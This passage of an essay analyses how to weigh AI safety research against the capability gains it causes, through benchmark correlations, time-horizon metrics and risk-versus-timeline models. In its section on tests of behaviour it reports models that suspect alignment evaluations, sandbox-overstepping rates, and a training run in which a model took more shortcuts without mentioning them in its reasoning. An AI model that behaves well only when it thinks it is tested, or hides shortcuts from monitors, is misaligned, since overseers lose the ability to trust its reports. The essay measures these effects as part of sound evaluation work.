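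Path counts have other weaknesses, several of which the proposal acknowledges. They treat a breakthrough and a minor trick alike, though an assessor could give important results more weight, for instance by counting a result double if two large AI companies adopt it. They also don't account for time. A discovery with two paths on each side this year may have two safety paths and 20 capability paths in three years, when it is too late to decide whether to publish it.

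### Why safety knowledge is harder to add up

Some safety results no longer hold when AI systems change. A tool for finding hidden goals in one kind of network may be useless for the next kind. The depreciation formula can represent this only as a steady decline. If 50 of 100 safety results depend on a design that developers abandon, the stock falls to 50 that year. A depreciation rate of 20 percent would put it at 80 and then keep reducing the value of results that still hold.

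Safety and capability knowledge may also depreciate at different rates. If a field adds the same number of results every year, its stock settles at that number divided by the annual depreciation rate, δ. Suppose safety adds 10 results a year and capability adds 100. If both depreciate at 20 percent, the stocks settle at 50 and 500, a safety-to-capability ratio of 0.10. If safety results instead depreciate at 40 percent, their stock settles at 25 and the ratio falls to 0.05.

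Nobody has a reliable way to estimate how fast knowledge depreciates, even for ordinary research. *Deflating Intangible Investment* (2021) reports that economists have tried to infer the rate from patent renewals, accounting write-offs, production statistics and company valuations, with very different results. Most of these methods need someone with money at stake. A patent owner who stops paying the renewal fee presumably thinks the patent is no longer worth it, but nobody pays a fee to keep a safety paper in force. Engineers can usually tell when an old training trick has stopped working, because the next model comes out worse than expected, but a safety method could fail unnoticed until a system did something dangerous.

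Measures of progress can undervalue negative results. Suppose a team proves that a popular method for detecting deception can't work, and twenty researchers move to something more promising. A path count may give the team no credit, because nobody builds on a method that fails. An estimate of the stock can even fall. If an assessor had counted 100 results and ten of them relied on the method, removing those ten and adding the new one lowers the stock to 91, although people know more about safety than before.

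Finally, nobody knows how much safety knowledge is enough, so a stock of 91 could be nearly all the world needs or a hundredth of it.

### Estimating a fraction instead

One reply to these problems is that some decisions don't require estimating a stock. To apply the remaining-work rule, we only need to know whether a project completes a larger fraction of the remaining safety research than of the remaining capability research, and a rough estimate of each fraction may be enough.

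For safety, the estimate would rest on a list of problems researchers think they must solve, with judgements of how hard each one is and how much of it the project would solve. Suppose the project would do a tenth of the work on one problem. Optimists think 4 problems of that size remain, and pessimists think 16. The project would then complete between 0.6 and 2.5 percent of the remaining safety research.

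For capability, the assessor could measure how much computing power the project saves. Suppose AGI requires 10,000 times today's effective computing power (actual computing power multiplied by gains in efficiency), or four tenfold increases. Making training 1 percent more efficient would cover about 0.1 percent of that distance, so the project would pass whether the optimists or the pessimists are right. Making training 20 percent more efficient would cover 2 percent, and the verdict would depend on who is right about the safety problems.

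The main weakness of an estimate like this is that the list omits problems nobody has thought of yet. This makes the remaining safety research look smaller than it is, so every project appears to complete a larger share of it than it really does. The assessor can allow for this by calculating how many times longer the list would have to be to reverse the verdict. For the project that makes training 1 percent more efficient, even the pessimists' list would have to be nearly six times as long. The project that makes training 20 percent more efficient would fail if the optimists had missed just one or two problems.

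## Using test scores of AI systems

Anyone with access to an AI system can test it, whereas a list of unsolved safety problems depends on researchers' judgement. If a safety project changes how a company trains a model, an assessor can test the model before and after the change and compare the gain in safety with the gain in capability. This only works if increases in the capability score sensibly reflect increases in capability, and if the safety score measures something other than capability, which many popular safety tests fail to do.

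### Three capability scores

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, so a single number can summarise much of the difference between them. One way to get that number is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most across a group of models. A model's value for this sum, called the first principal component, serves as its capability score. The group's average score is 0, so a model's score falls if stronger models join the group.

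The Epoch Capabilities Index works over longer periods. Epoch AI combines results from many tests and infers each test's difficulty from models that took several tests. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a 10-point gain is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Like degrees Celsius, the scores have an arbitrary zero, so an assessor should compare only gains. New results can shift the scores slightly, even for old models. Scores can also be too high for models trained to do well on particular tests.

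METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures capability in human working time. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each task takes them. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

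METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the horizon doesn't mean that GPT-5 has an even chance at every task of that length. Nor does it mean that GPT-5 can work alone for that long.

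These tasks have become too easy for recent models. In May 2026 METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding in the title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

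Epoch AI has seen a similar gap between test scores and performance at real work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on its index, but neither they nor four other models met the standard for an employee when tried on tasks from Epoch AI's own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). A project that improves judgement could therefore greatly increase capability as a side effect, and tests with automatic scoring would miss the increase.

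### Levels, growth rates and equal steps

The time horizon has the advantage of being measured in minutes, which have a true zero, but its value depends heavily on which tasks METR includes. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. The measured improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 therefore became 2.4 to 3.6 times as large, depending on the version of GPT-4, although none of the models had changed.

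Growth rates seem more reliable than levels, at least within one set of tasks. METR estimates the length of a task from the people who completed it and ignores those who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for the failures raises the time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. It could still be wrong if the people who tried the harder tasks were also more skilled, but this possible bias remains untested.

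Even with a reliable doubling time, safety can appear to fall behind capability or keep pace with it, depending on whether capability is counted in hours or in doublings. According to Newsroom America, the time horizon in METR's original plot doubled every four months. At that rate it would grow from 1 hour to 8 in one year and from 8 to 64 in the next. Suppose a safety score rises by 10 points in each of those years. The safety gain per added hour of horizon then falls from 1.4 points to 0.18. But when Epoch AI launched its index, a doubling of the horizon corresponded to about 5 index points. If that relationship held, capability would rise by 15 index points each year, and the ratio of safety gain to capability gain would stay at 0.67.

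Counting doublings isn't always right either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An assessor who counted doublings would give the two steps equal weight and overstate the capability progress in the first.

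### One ability, several numbers

An assessor also has to decide what counts as passing a test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants.

The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When one success was enough to count a family of question variants as solved, they scored 100 percent. When they had to be right on every repeated try and variant, they averaged 86 percent. The same ability can therefore appear as a failure rate of 0, 3 or 14 percent. Some of the drop comes from requiring several correct answers in a row, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time will be right four times in a row only about 89 percent of the time.

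The choice of score matters even more for weaker models. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the at-least-once score ranged only from 98.5 to 100 percent, while the consistent score ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 percent. A training method that raised the least consistent model's scores to those of the most consistent would add at most 1.5 points of capability on the at-least-once score and about 74 points on the consistent score.

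Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so these figures don't describe easy questions in general. But the gap matters for safety projects, many of which try to make systems more dependable. An agent that deletes the wrong file once in 30 attempts is both a hazard and a poor product. Fixing that problem has almost no side effect on measured capability if an assessor uses the best of several tries, but it may count as both safety and capability progress in the ratio if the assessor requires consistency.

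### Safety tests that measure capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) investigates how far common safety tests measure anything separate from general capability. It defines "safetywashing" as presenting capability progress as safety progress. For example, a company might train a larger model, see its score rise on a test of truthfulness, and announce that its AI has become safer.

Their method has three steps:

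1. They collected test results for 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions. Twelve of the tests measure capability, including mathematics, medical knowledge and common-sense reasoning. The rest were safety tests, which they rescored where necessary so that a higher number always meant safer.
2. They calculated the first principal component of the twelve capability tests and used it to give every model a capability score. This one number accounted for 78.3 percent of the variation among base models and 70.8 percent among chat models.
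3. They calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety score. It is 100 percent if both scores put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −100 percent if one order is the reverse of the other.

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5 percent. The capability tests in their study had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. The researchers treat correlations below 40 percent as low.

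The table gives some of the results for chat models.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people are likely to prefer | 78.7% |
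| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attempts by users to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
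| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests were closely correlated with general capability. Ren and colleagues also compared the safety scores with the computing power used to train each model, and found much the same pattern. For MT-Bench, the correlation with computing power was 79.8 percent. A developer could therefore improve on many of these tests just by using more computing power in training.

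A test's research area was a poor guide to its correlation with capability. Among tests of robustness, ANLI, a set of language questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, had a correlation of 81.5 percent, while resistance to jailbreaks had a negative one. Results also differed within a single test of social bias. The correlation was −37.3 percent on questions with too little information to answer, and 76.8 percent on questions that the test's creators had included as a comparison, which did contain the answer. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on these comparison questions as a measure of safety.

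Sometimes a different formula is enough to separate safety from capability. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident, which helps people judge when to rely on it. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's stated probability and what turns out to be true. For yes-or-no predictions it splits into two parts. If p is the share of answers that are correct at confidence level c, then

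Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p × (1 − p)

The first part of the Brier score measures calibration, and the second gets smaller as a model becomes more accurate. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is right 90 percent of the time and always reports 99 percent confidence is overconfident, yet it gets a better, lower score of about 0.10. In the language tests, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while a measure based only on the calibration part had a correlation of 20.1 percent.

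### What a low correlation leaves open

Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a safety test is good. A test that gave every model a random score would have a correlation of about zero and would measure nothing. A low correlation rules out only one flaw, so someone still has to argue that a higher score would mean less harm.

A low correlation can also come from a lack of variation in scores. The models' scores on MACHIAVELLI were all fairly close together, so small differences could decide their order. With a sample of only 26 models, a measured correlation of 40 percent is compatible with a true correlation of roughly 0 to 70 percent. The uncertainty is even larger because several of the models come from the same families. The 40 percent threshold is therefore best treated as a rough guide, and Discrim-Eval's measured correlation of 33.2 percent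 doesn't clearly show that its true correlation is below 40 percent.

Strong negative correlations with capability mean something different from strong positive ones. The WMDP safety score rises when a model answers questions about dangerous subjects incorrectly, so it is close to an inverted capability test. It correlates with capability as strongly as ETHICS does, but negatively. The score is useful because ordinary progress lowers it. A safety project that removes a model's knowledge of weapons while leaving its other abilities intact has achieved something that a larger model would not have achieved by default.

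A property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability. Truthful answers are valuable whether they come from safety research or from a bigger training run. But if larger models will become more truthful anyway, a project devoted to truthfulness makes that gain arrive sooner and contributes less to safety than the score suggests. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers concentrate on problems that will persist as models grow.

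These correlations can change. Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI may have measured something distinct in earlier models before its scores became nearly indistinguishable from general performance. They tested models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are far weaker than today's, and they advise recalculating the correlations whenever developers adopt new training methods. An assessor who wants to use a safety test in 2026 should recalculate its correlation on 2026 models rather than copy a percentage from the table.

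### Testing a method before and after

A correlation across many models describes what usually happens, but a particular project may be an exception. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) suggest testing the project's method directly, by measuring a safety score and some general capability scores before and after applying it. For an image classifier, the capability score might be accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For an agent that learns by trial and error, it might be the reward earned in Atari games.

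The main example is anomaly detection, the ability to notice when an input is unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image classifiers are usually better at this, so a plot of the two scores shows an upward trend. A method makes a classifier safer than ordinary progress would have done only if it lifts the classifier above this trend, rather than moving it along the trend. Higher accuracy alone can improve anomaly detection only up to a limit. In a similar plot, the trend reached an anomaly-detection score of only about 88 percent at perfect accuracy.

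Suppose that, across existing models, each extra point of capability is associated with an extra half point of safety. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Method | Safety gain | Capability gain | Safety gain expected from capability | Extra safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 2 | −2 |

Methods A and B look equally good to someone who reports only the safety score, but their ratios of safety to capability are 1.25 and 0.5. The slope of the trend, 0.5, acts as the break-even ratio. This resembles the world-average rule, except that the slope describes how safety and capability vary between models, not how much of each the world's researchers are producing. If other safety projects were adding much more safety than the trend predicts, a method's ratio could exceed the slope and still fall below the world average.

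If the trend slopes downward, as it does for sycophancy, the simple ratio can mislead. Suppose each extra point of capability normally lowers safety by half a point. Method C raises capability by 4 points without making the model more sycophantic. Its ratio is zero, but it prevented a 2-point loss of safety. The extra safety relative to the trend is therefore a better figure to report than the ratio.

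The ratio of safety gain to capability gain also becomes unstable when the capability gain is small. If a method raises safety by 5 points and capability by 0.2, and the capability measurement could be off by 0.5 either way, the true capability change lies between −0.3 and 0.7. The ratio could then be about 7, 1,000, or negative. Publishing the two changes with their margins of error is much more informative.

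Hendrycks and Mazeika go further and advise cautious researchers to aim for no effect on general capability. One objection is that some safety problems can only be studied in more capable systems. They reply that many neglected safety problems don't require such systems, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build them, since so many people already work on that. The argument for waiting is persuasive when a similar system will soon exist anyway, but weaker if a problem takes years to solve and appears only in the newest models.

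Ren and colleagues worry that researchers won't consistently compare a model with itself. They mention earlier work on whether image classifiers can cope with blurred or noisy pictures. The original safety measures in that work corrected for general accuracy, but later papers gradually moved to measures that didn't, so a more capable classifier could score better without being any more robust for its level of accuracy. They would rather build the correction into the test, as with calibration.

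A before-and-after test also measures only the project's effects on the model being tested. If another laboratory uses an idea from the project to train a larger model, or if the new version is so popular with customers that the developer can afford more chips, the capability scores won't reflect it.

### General competence or commercial value

Whether those extra sales belong in the denominator depends on what capability means. Hendrycks and Mazeika count general abilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning and making a series of decisions. Others count anything that makes AI more valuable to its users.

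In the argument about side effects that followed Altman's 2023 interview, one participant pointed out that unreliable systems are useless for many applications. Research that makes AI more robust, or stops it from confidently stating falsehoods, will therefore make products more valuable even if the researchers care only about safety. The other side answered that commercial value differs from general capability. Training an image classifier to resist manipulated pictures typically lowers its accuracy on ordinary ones, so they thought it made little sense to call this capability research. They added that if such training ever became the best way to raise accuracy, capability researchers would rush to work on it, and safety researchers should then move to something else.

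Even so, the participant who had raised the commercial effects thought "anything that makes AI more valuable" was too vague a definition to justify giving up useful safety work.

The wide definition awkwardly makes alignment one kind of capability progress, because AI is generally more useful when it does what people intend. A chess program that wins more games is then both more capable and better aligned with a programmer who wanted it to win. But faster chips also make AI more useful, without improving its aims. And a highly competent system with no concern for anyone could still be profitable for as long as its owner could control it, so a company can sell useful products without solving every alignment problem.

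Whether training on human preferences, the method behind InstructGPT, counts as safety progress depends on the definition of safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that users prefer smarter models, so a model that learns to satisfy them on tasks like summarising and writing code will tend to become more capable in general. Scores on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena correlate highly with general capability, which fits this argument. Ren and colleagues allow that alignment might still matter in rare, dangerous cases, but these tests don't cover those cases.

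InstructGPT's safety gain can be measured as the 20-point fall in made-up information. Standard tests of reading and translation give no usable ratio of safety gain to capability gain, because early versions did worse on them. If capability means usefulness, the contractors' preferences can measure it. Two equally good models would each win half the comparisons, and InstructGPT won about 85 percent, a gain of 35 points. The ratio is then 20/35, or about 0.57. Someone who regards the contractors' preferences as evidence of alignment would put those 35 points in the numerator instead.

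These ratios can only be judged against the world's ratio, calculated in the same way. A wider definition of capability also increases the world's capability progress, because it includes better interfaces, faster replies and every other improvement that customers pay for. For example, if the world adds 10 units of safety, 100 units of general competence and 300 units of usefulness in a year, its ratio is 0.10 when capability means competence and 0.033 when it means usefulness. A project that adds 1 unit of safety, 1 of competence and 60 of usefulness is above the world's ratio under the narrow definition, with a ratio of 1, but below it under the wide definition, with a ratio of 0.017.

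The choice of capability measure should depend on what the assessor is worried about. If the worry is that people will build dangerous systems too soon, usefulness matters mainly because it pays for research. An assessor can then use general competence as the denominator and add an estimate of how much research the extra revenue funds. Suppose a safer product brings in an additional $1 billion, and the developer spends 40 percent of it on computing power for research. OpenAI and Anthropic together have recently spent about $15 billion a quarter on such computing power, or about $60 billion a year, so the extra $400 million would add only about 0.7 percent.

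Revenue that would have arrived anyway shouldn't count. In the same argument, a critic blamed InstructGPT for making ChatGPT possible much earlier, which drew Google and billions of dollars into the competition. The reply was that the excitement came from OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT free to the public. Anthropic had trained a very similar system earlier and used it for research without attracting much attention. On this view, an assessor judging the training method and the release separately would attribute most of the added capability to the release.

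### Models that suspect a test

Tests of how models behave seem to be the best candidates for the numerator, since the study of chat models found several of them to be distinct from general capability. Recent results look impressive. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's new model overstepped its limits in 3.1 percent of cases in one set of tests, about a twelfth of the earlier Mythos 5's rate of 39 percent.

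A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this possibility without believing it. It might also behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, but test scores alone can't show whether it does.

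Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of the cases where it suspects a test and in 40 percent of the cases where it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 10 percent of cases, its overall failure rate is about 36 percent. If a later version has the same two rates but suspects a test in 96 percent of cases, its overall failure rate is about 3.5 percent. The safety score has improved about tenfold, but the model is just as likely to misbehave when it doesn't suspect a test.

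These invented figures come close to the fall that Anthropic reported, but some evidence suggests that suspicion doesn't explain all of it. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, had a failure rate of 3.3 percent on the same tests, although it voiced suspicion less often than Mythos 5.2. If suspicion were the main cause of good behaviour, Opus 5.5 should have done noticeably worse. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can suspect that it is being tested without saying so.

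Recognising a test is also an ability, and it will probably improve as models get better at reasoning about their situation. Capability progress could then directly raise the safety score, which is the numerator of the ratio used to compare the two. Testing a model before and after training has the same weakness. If a training method makes a model both more careful and more likely to suspect it is being tested, an assessor should compare its behaviour at similar levels of suspicion before crediting the method with the whole improvement.

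Measured misconduct can also fall because a model stops mentioning it. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. An assessor who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have recorded a large safety gain, even though the run had made the model's reasoning a worse guide to its behaviour and so less useful for catching misconduct.

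## Converting both sides into risk and time

A safety score is useful to a funder only if it helps predict whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Instead of using such scores, an assessor can estimate the dual-useness ratio directly by comparing how much a project improves the chance of success with how much it shortens timelines.

The estimate needs three numbers: how much the project lowers the risk (r), how many weeks sooner AI arrives because of it (t), and how much risk each lost week adds (w). The project helps if

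r > w × t

This is the net-effect rule with safety progress measured by how much it reduces risk. Nobody has to decide how many papers equal a point on a test, but all three numbers are guesses about the future.

### The effect on safety

Percentages of risk are awkward to add. If two projects would each halve a risk of 60 percent, the two together don't bring it to zero. Gan avoids this by working with the hazard, which is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if it hasn't happened yet. If H is the hazard added up over the whole period, then

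chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

A total of 0.29 gives a 25 percent chance, and a total of 1.39 gives 75 percent. Gan measures safety knowledge by the logarithm of the factor by which it cuts the hazard. Knowledge that halves the hazard adds 0.69 to the stock, and halving it again adds another 0.69, so contributions can be summed. This gives safety knowledge a unit, but someone still has to guess how much safer a result will make future systems.

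It helps to break the guess into parts. Take an invented project that trains AI agents to report their own mistakes. An assessor might believe that:

- 10 percent of the hazard comes from mistakes that agents cover up;
- the method has a 20 percent chance of working on much more capable agents;
- if it works, there is a 50 percent chance that the leading developers will use it;
- if they use it, it will prevent half of these disasters.

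Multiplying the four figures gives a 0.5 percent cut in the hazard. If each figure could be half or twice as large, the result could range from 0.03 to 8 percent. The extremes are unlikely because some errors would cancel out, so a range of 0.1 to 2 percent would be reasonable.

### The effect on arrival time

In the 2023 argument about side effects, the participant who proposed the net-effect rule gave rough estimates. If 10 percent more people worked on capability, progress might speed up by only about 3 percent, because each added researcher contributes less and progress depends heavily on computing power. If safety researchers made up 10 percent of the field and completely ignored their side effects, they would speed up capability progress by less than 1 percent, because they aren't trying to advance it.

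Suppose AGI is ten years away. Progress that is 3 percent faster brings it forward by about 15 weeks, and progress that is 1 percent faster by about 5 weeks. If the field has 10,000 people (also an invented figure), 1,000 safety researchers share responsibility for those 5 weeks. A team of ten that worked for the whole decade would account for less than nine hours of that time.

One reply was that some of the most valuable ideas in AI come from safety researchers, with learning from human feedback as the main example. In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, Mckernon and Shovelain point to two capability papers that cited Anthropic's research on the inner workings of language models as a core motivation. They also quote an anonymous expert who thinks top researchers "single handedly contribute to large amounts of total progress".

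The participant who gave the figures replied that capability researchers also have plenty of clever ideas, and that the field has repeatedly overrated such ideas compared with paying for bigger models. In this participant's view, safety-minded people sped up AI mainly by training GPT-3, which was a deliberate capability advance and not a by-product of safety work.

Both sides could be right about the averages. If 100 safety projects together lose five weeks and one of them loses four, the other 99 lose less than two hours each on average. The 1 percent figure is therefore a sensible starting point for an ordinary project but a poor one for a method that companies are about to build into their main product.

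Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was such a method. Christiano (2023) defends having worked on it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. In the post's discussion, a critic guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, in a year when the total was $200 billion to $500 billion. The person who replied estimated that 2 to 5 percent more investment might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year, and put the overall effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks.

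The critic thought this money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does, which would make its effect three to five times larger. That raises the estimate from one or two weeks to 3 to 10 weeks. The critic also saw a small chance of a much larger effect through a race between companies.

They also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success came from human feedback. One side thought a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have caused nearly as much excitement. The critic pointed to an early Microsoft chatbot that seemed to have had only that training, and judged it commercially unviable. If human feedback deserves between a tenth and a half of the credit (an invented range), it brought AGI forward by between 0.1 and 5 weeks, a fiftyfold range even though people could already use the product.

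Another disagreement was about work that others would soon have done anyway. The critic argued that if others would soon have developed human feedback, the research achieved nothing for safety either. The reply was that most research mainly makes things happen sooner. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, objects to using other people's likely progress as an excuse for acceleration, and argues that acceleration does much more harm than it appears to.

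For the project on reporting mistakes, let t be half a week, with a range from 0.1 to 2 weeks.

### What a lost week costs

Gan takes the baseline's risk judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In that example, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed, and a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 40 percent, an average of 0.67 percentage points a week. In a milder version, the chance falls from 25 to 10 percent, or 0.29 points a week.

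The two versions are closer than these averages suggest. In both, the pause removes about 63 percent of the total hazard, or about 2 percent per week. A project that cuts the hazard by 1 percent is therefore worth about half a week of pause, whether the starting risk is 75 or 25 percent. People who disagree about the overall danger can still agree on how many days a project is worth if they express both sides as a share of the hazard.

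Gan chose to read the AI Futures Project's 40 percent as the result of an early pause, and that reading makes time look valuable. A week of delay later on might help less. Gan separates the risk that builds up while a dangerous system exists from the risk of each new step in capability. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each step, but it also means living with each dangerous system for more weeks.

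*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 75 percent with almost no safety effort, and at 7 percent with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work. This implies a lower figure, with the hazard falling by about 0.6 percent a week over the 520 weeks. Even this overstates the effect of time, since cooperation and extra effort account for part of the improvement.

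Delaying superintelligence can also lead to deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day, many of whom a safe superintelligence might have saved. That is about 0.015 percent of the world's population each week. If a week of safety work removes 2 percent of the remaining risk, waiting saves more lives among people alive today than it loses, until the risk falls to around 1 percent. Bostrom finds that both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch, because the risk either drops quickly or hardly drops at all. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, criticises the focus on people alive today. Someone who also cares about future generations will accept much longer delays.

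Losing a week could even reduce risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that a world already living with dangerous technology may be safer if it moves through that period quickly. In their simulation, a ten-year leap forward raises the chance of long-term survival by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65 percent. In a later version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), they conclude that the lowest-risk rate of technological growth is typically positive and may be high.

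These results apply when all technologies speed up together. If dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, the chance of long-term survival can fall to zero. A capability side effect is closer to this second case. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competition between companies. In its model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but raises the risk in some conditions and lowers it in others.

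### Work that has to happen in sequence

One alignment researcher built a toy model in which, unlike in the discussion so far, extra research can't always make up for a lost week. In this model, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that different people can work on at once, but each piece takes 25 years no matter how many people work on it.

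If AGI is 26 years away, the 25 years of serial work can finish with one year to spare. A project that brings AGI forward by two years leaves only 24, so the serial work would finish a year too late, even if the project completes all 900 person-years of the other work. The project would still easily pass the remaining-work rule, because it does 90 percent of the safety work and uses up only 8 percent of the time. The rule fails here because it treats all person-years of safety research as interchangeable, and the other work can't replace the serial work.

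The model's author thinks theory is the most serial kind of alignment research. Some fields advanced only after a new generation had grown up with better concepts, and general relativity took years of concentrated thought. Observing how current systems behave is easier to divide among many people. The author suspects that anyone offering two units of alignment progress for one of capability progress is giving up serial time for work that was never the bottleneck.

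The size of the loss depends on how precisely the dates are known. Suppose instead that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 16 and 36 years from now (the figures in this variation are invented). The serial work then has a 55 percent chance of finishing in time, and losing two years lowers that to 45 percent. If other people would have finished the parallel work anyway, the project lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points and gains nothing. But if they had only a 50 percent chance of finishing it, the project raises the chance that everything gets done from about 28 to 45 percent, which is well worth the two years.

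The threat also disappears if the serial pieces are short. If each took 10 years, they would be finished well before AGI even on the shortened 24-year schedule, and only the parallel work could be late. AI assistants might also speed up the serial work. If they tripled its speed in the last five years before AGI, the 25-year pieces would be finished after 21 years, three years before AGI.

The model's author expects at most a handful of years between the first weak AGI and the end of the race, and doubts that a rush of new researchers could do the serial work in that time. AI help could change this if theory is slow mainly because people need decades to absorb new concepts. But AI that speeds up theory will probably speed up capability research too, and so shorten those last five years. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so an assessor who relies on the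 serial-time argument should say which effect they expect to be larger.

### Weighting the two growth rates

Even without serial work, safety research that grows as fast as capability may not be enough. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, models the hazard as rising with the world's total consumption, which depends on technology, and falling with its safety effort. If C is consumption, S is safety effort and k is a constant, then

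hazard = k × C^ε × S^(−β)

The power ε shows how strongly consumption raises the hazard, and β shows how strongly safety lowers it. To see what happens over time, take logarithms of both sides. The logarithm of the hazard equals a constant plus ε times the logarithm of C, minus β times the logarithm of S. Growth rates are changes in logarithms, so

growth of hazard = ε × growth of C − β × growth of S

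When C and S grow at the same rate, the hazard stays constant only if ε and β are equal. If both grow by 3 percent a year, with ε at 1 and β at 0.5, the hazard grows by 1.5 percent a year. With ε at 0.5 and β at 1, it shrinks by 1.5 percent a year.

A constant hazard isn't safe either. At 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving a century is about 37 percent, and the chance of surviving a thousand years is less than 1 in 20,000. Long-term survival requires the hazard to keep falling towards zero.

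To judge an AI project with this formula, let C stand for the world's capability research and S for its safety research. A project that adds c and s lowers the hazard if

s/S > (ε/β) × c/C

The world-average rule is the special case in which ε equals β. If ε is twice β, a project has to raise the world's safety research by more than 2 percent for every 1 percent it adds to capability. If 3 percent of research is on safety, the break-even ratio then rises from 0.031 to 0.062.

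The weights also partly solve the problem of bent scales. If someone measures capability by the square root of computing power rather than computing power itself, each small percentage gain halves but ε doubles, so the verdict stays the same. Because ε depends on the measure, an assessor can't take it from a study that used one measure and apply it to another.

In the later model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the safety side is the share of possible consumption that society gives up. In their simulation, the hazard is proportional to technology and to the square of the share that people still consume. When technology doubles, people have to give up 29 percent of what they could now consume to keep the hazard where it was, but they still consume 41 percent more than before.

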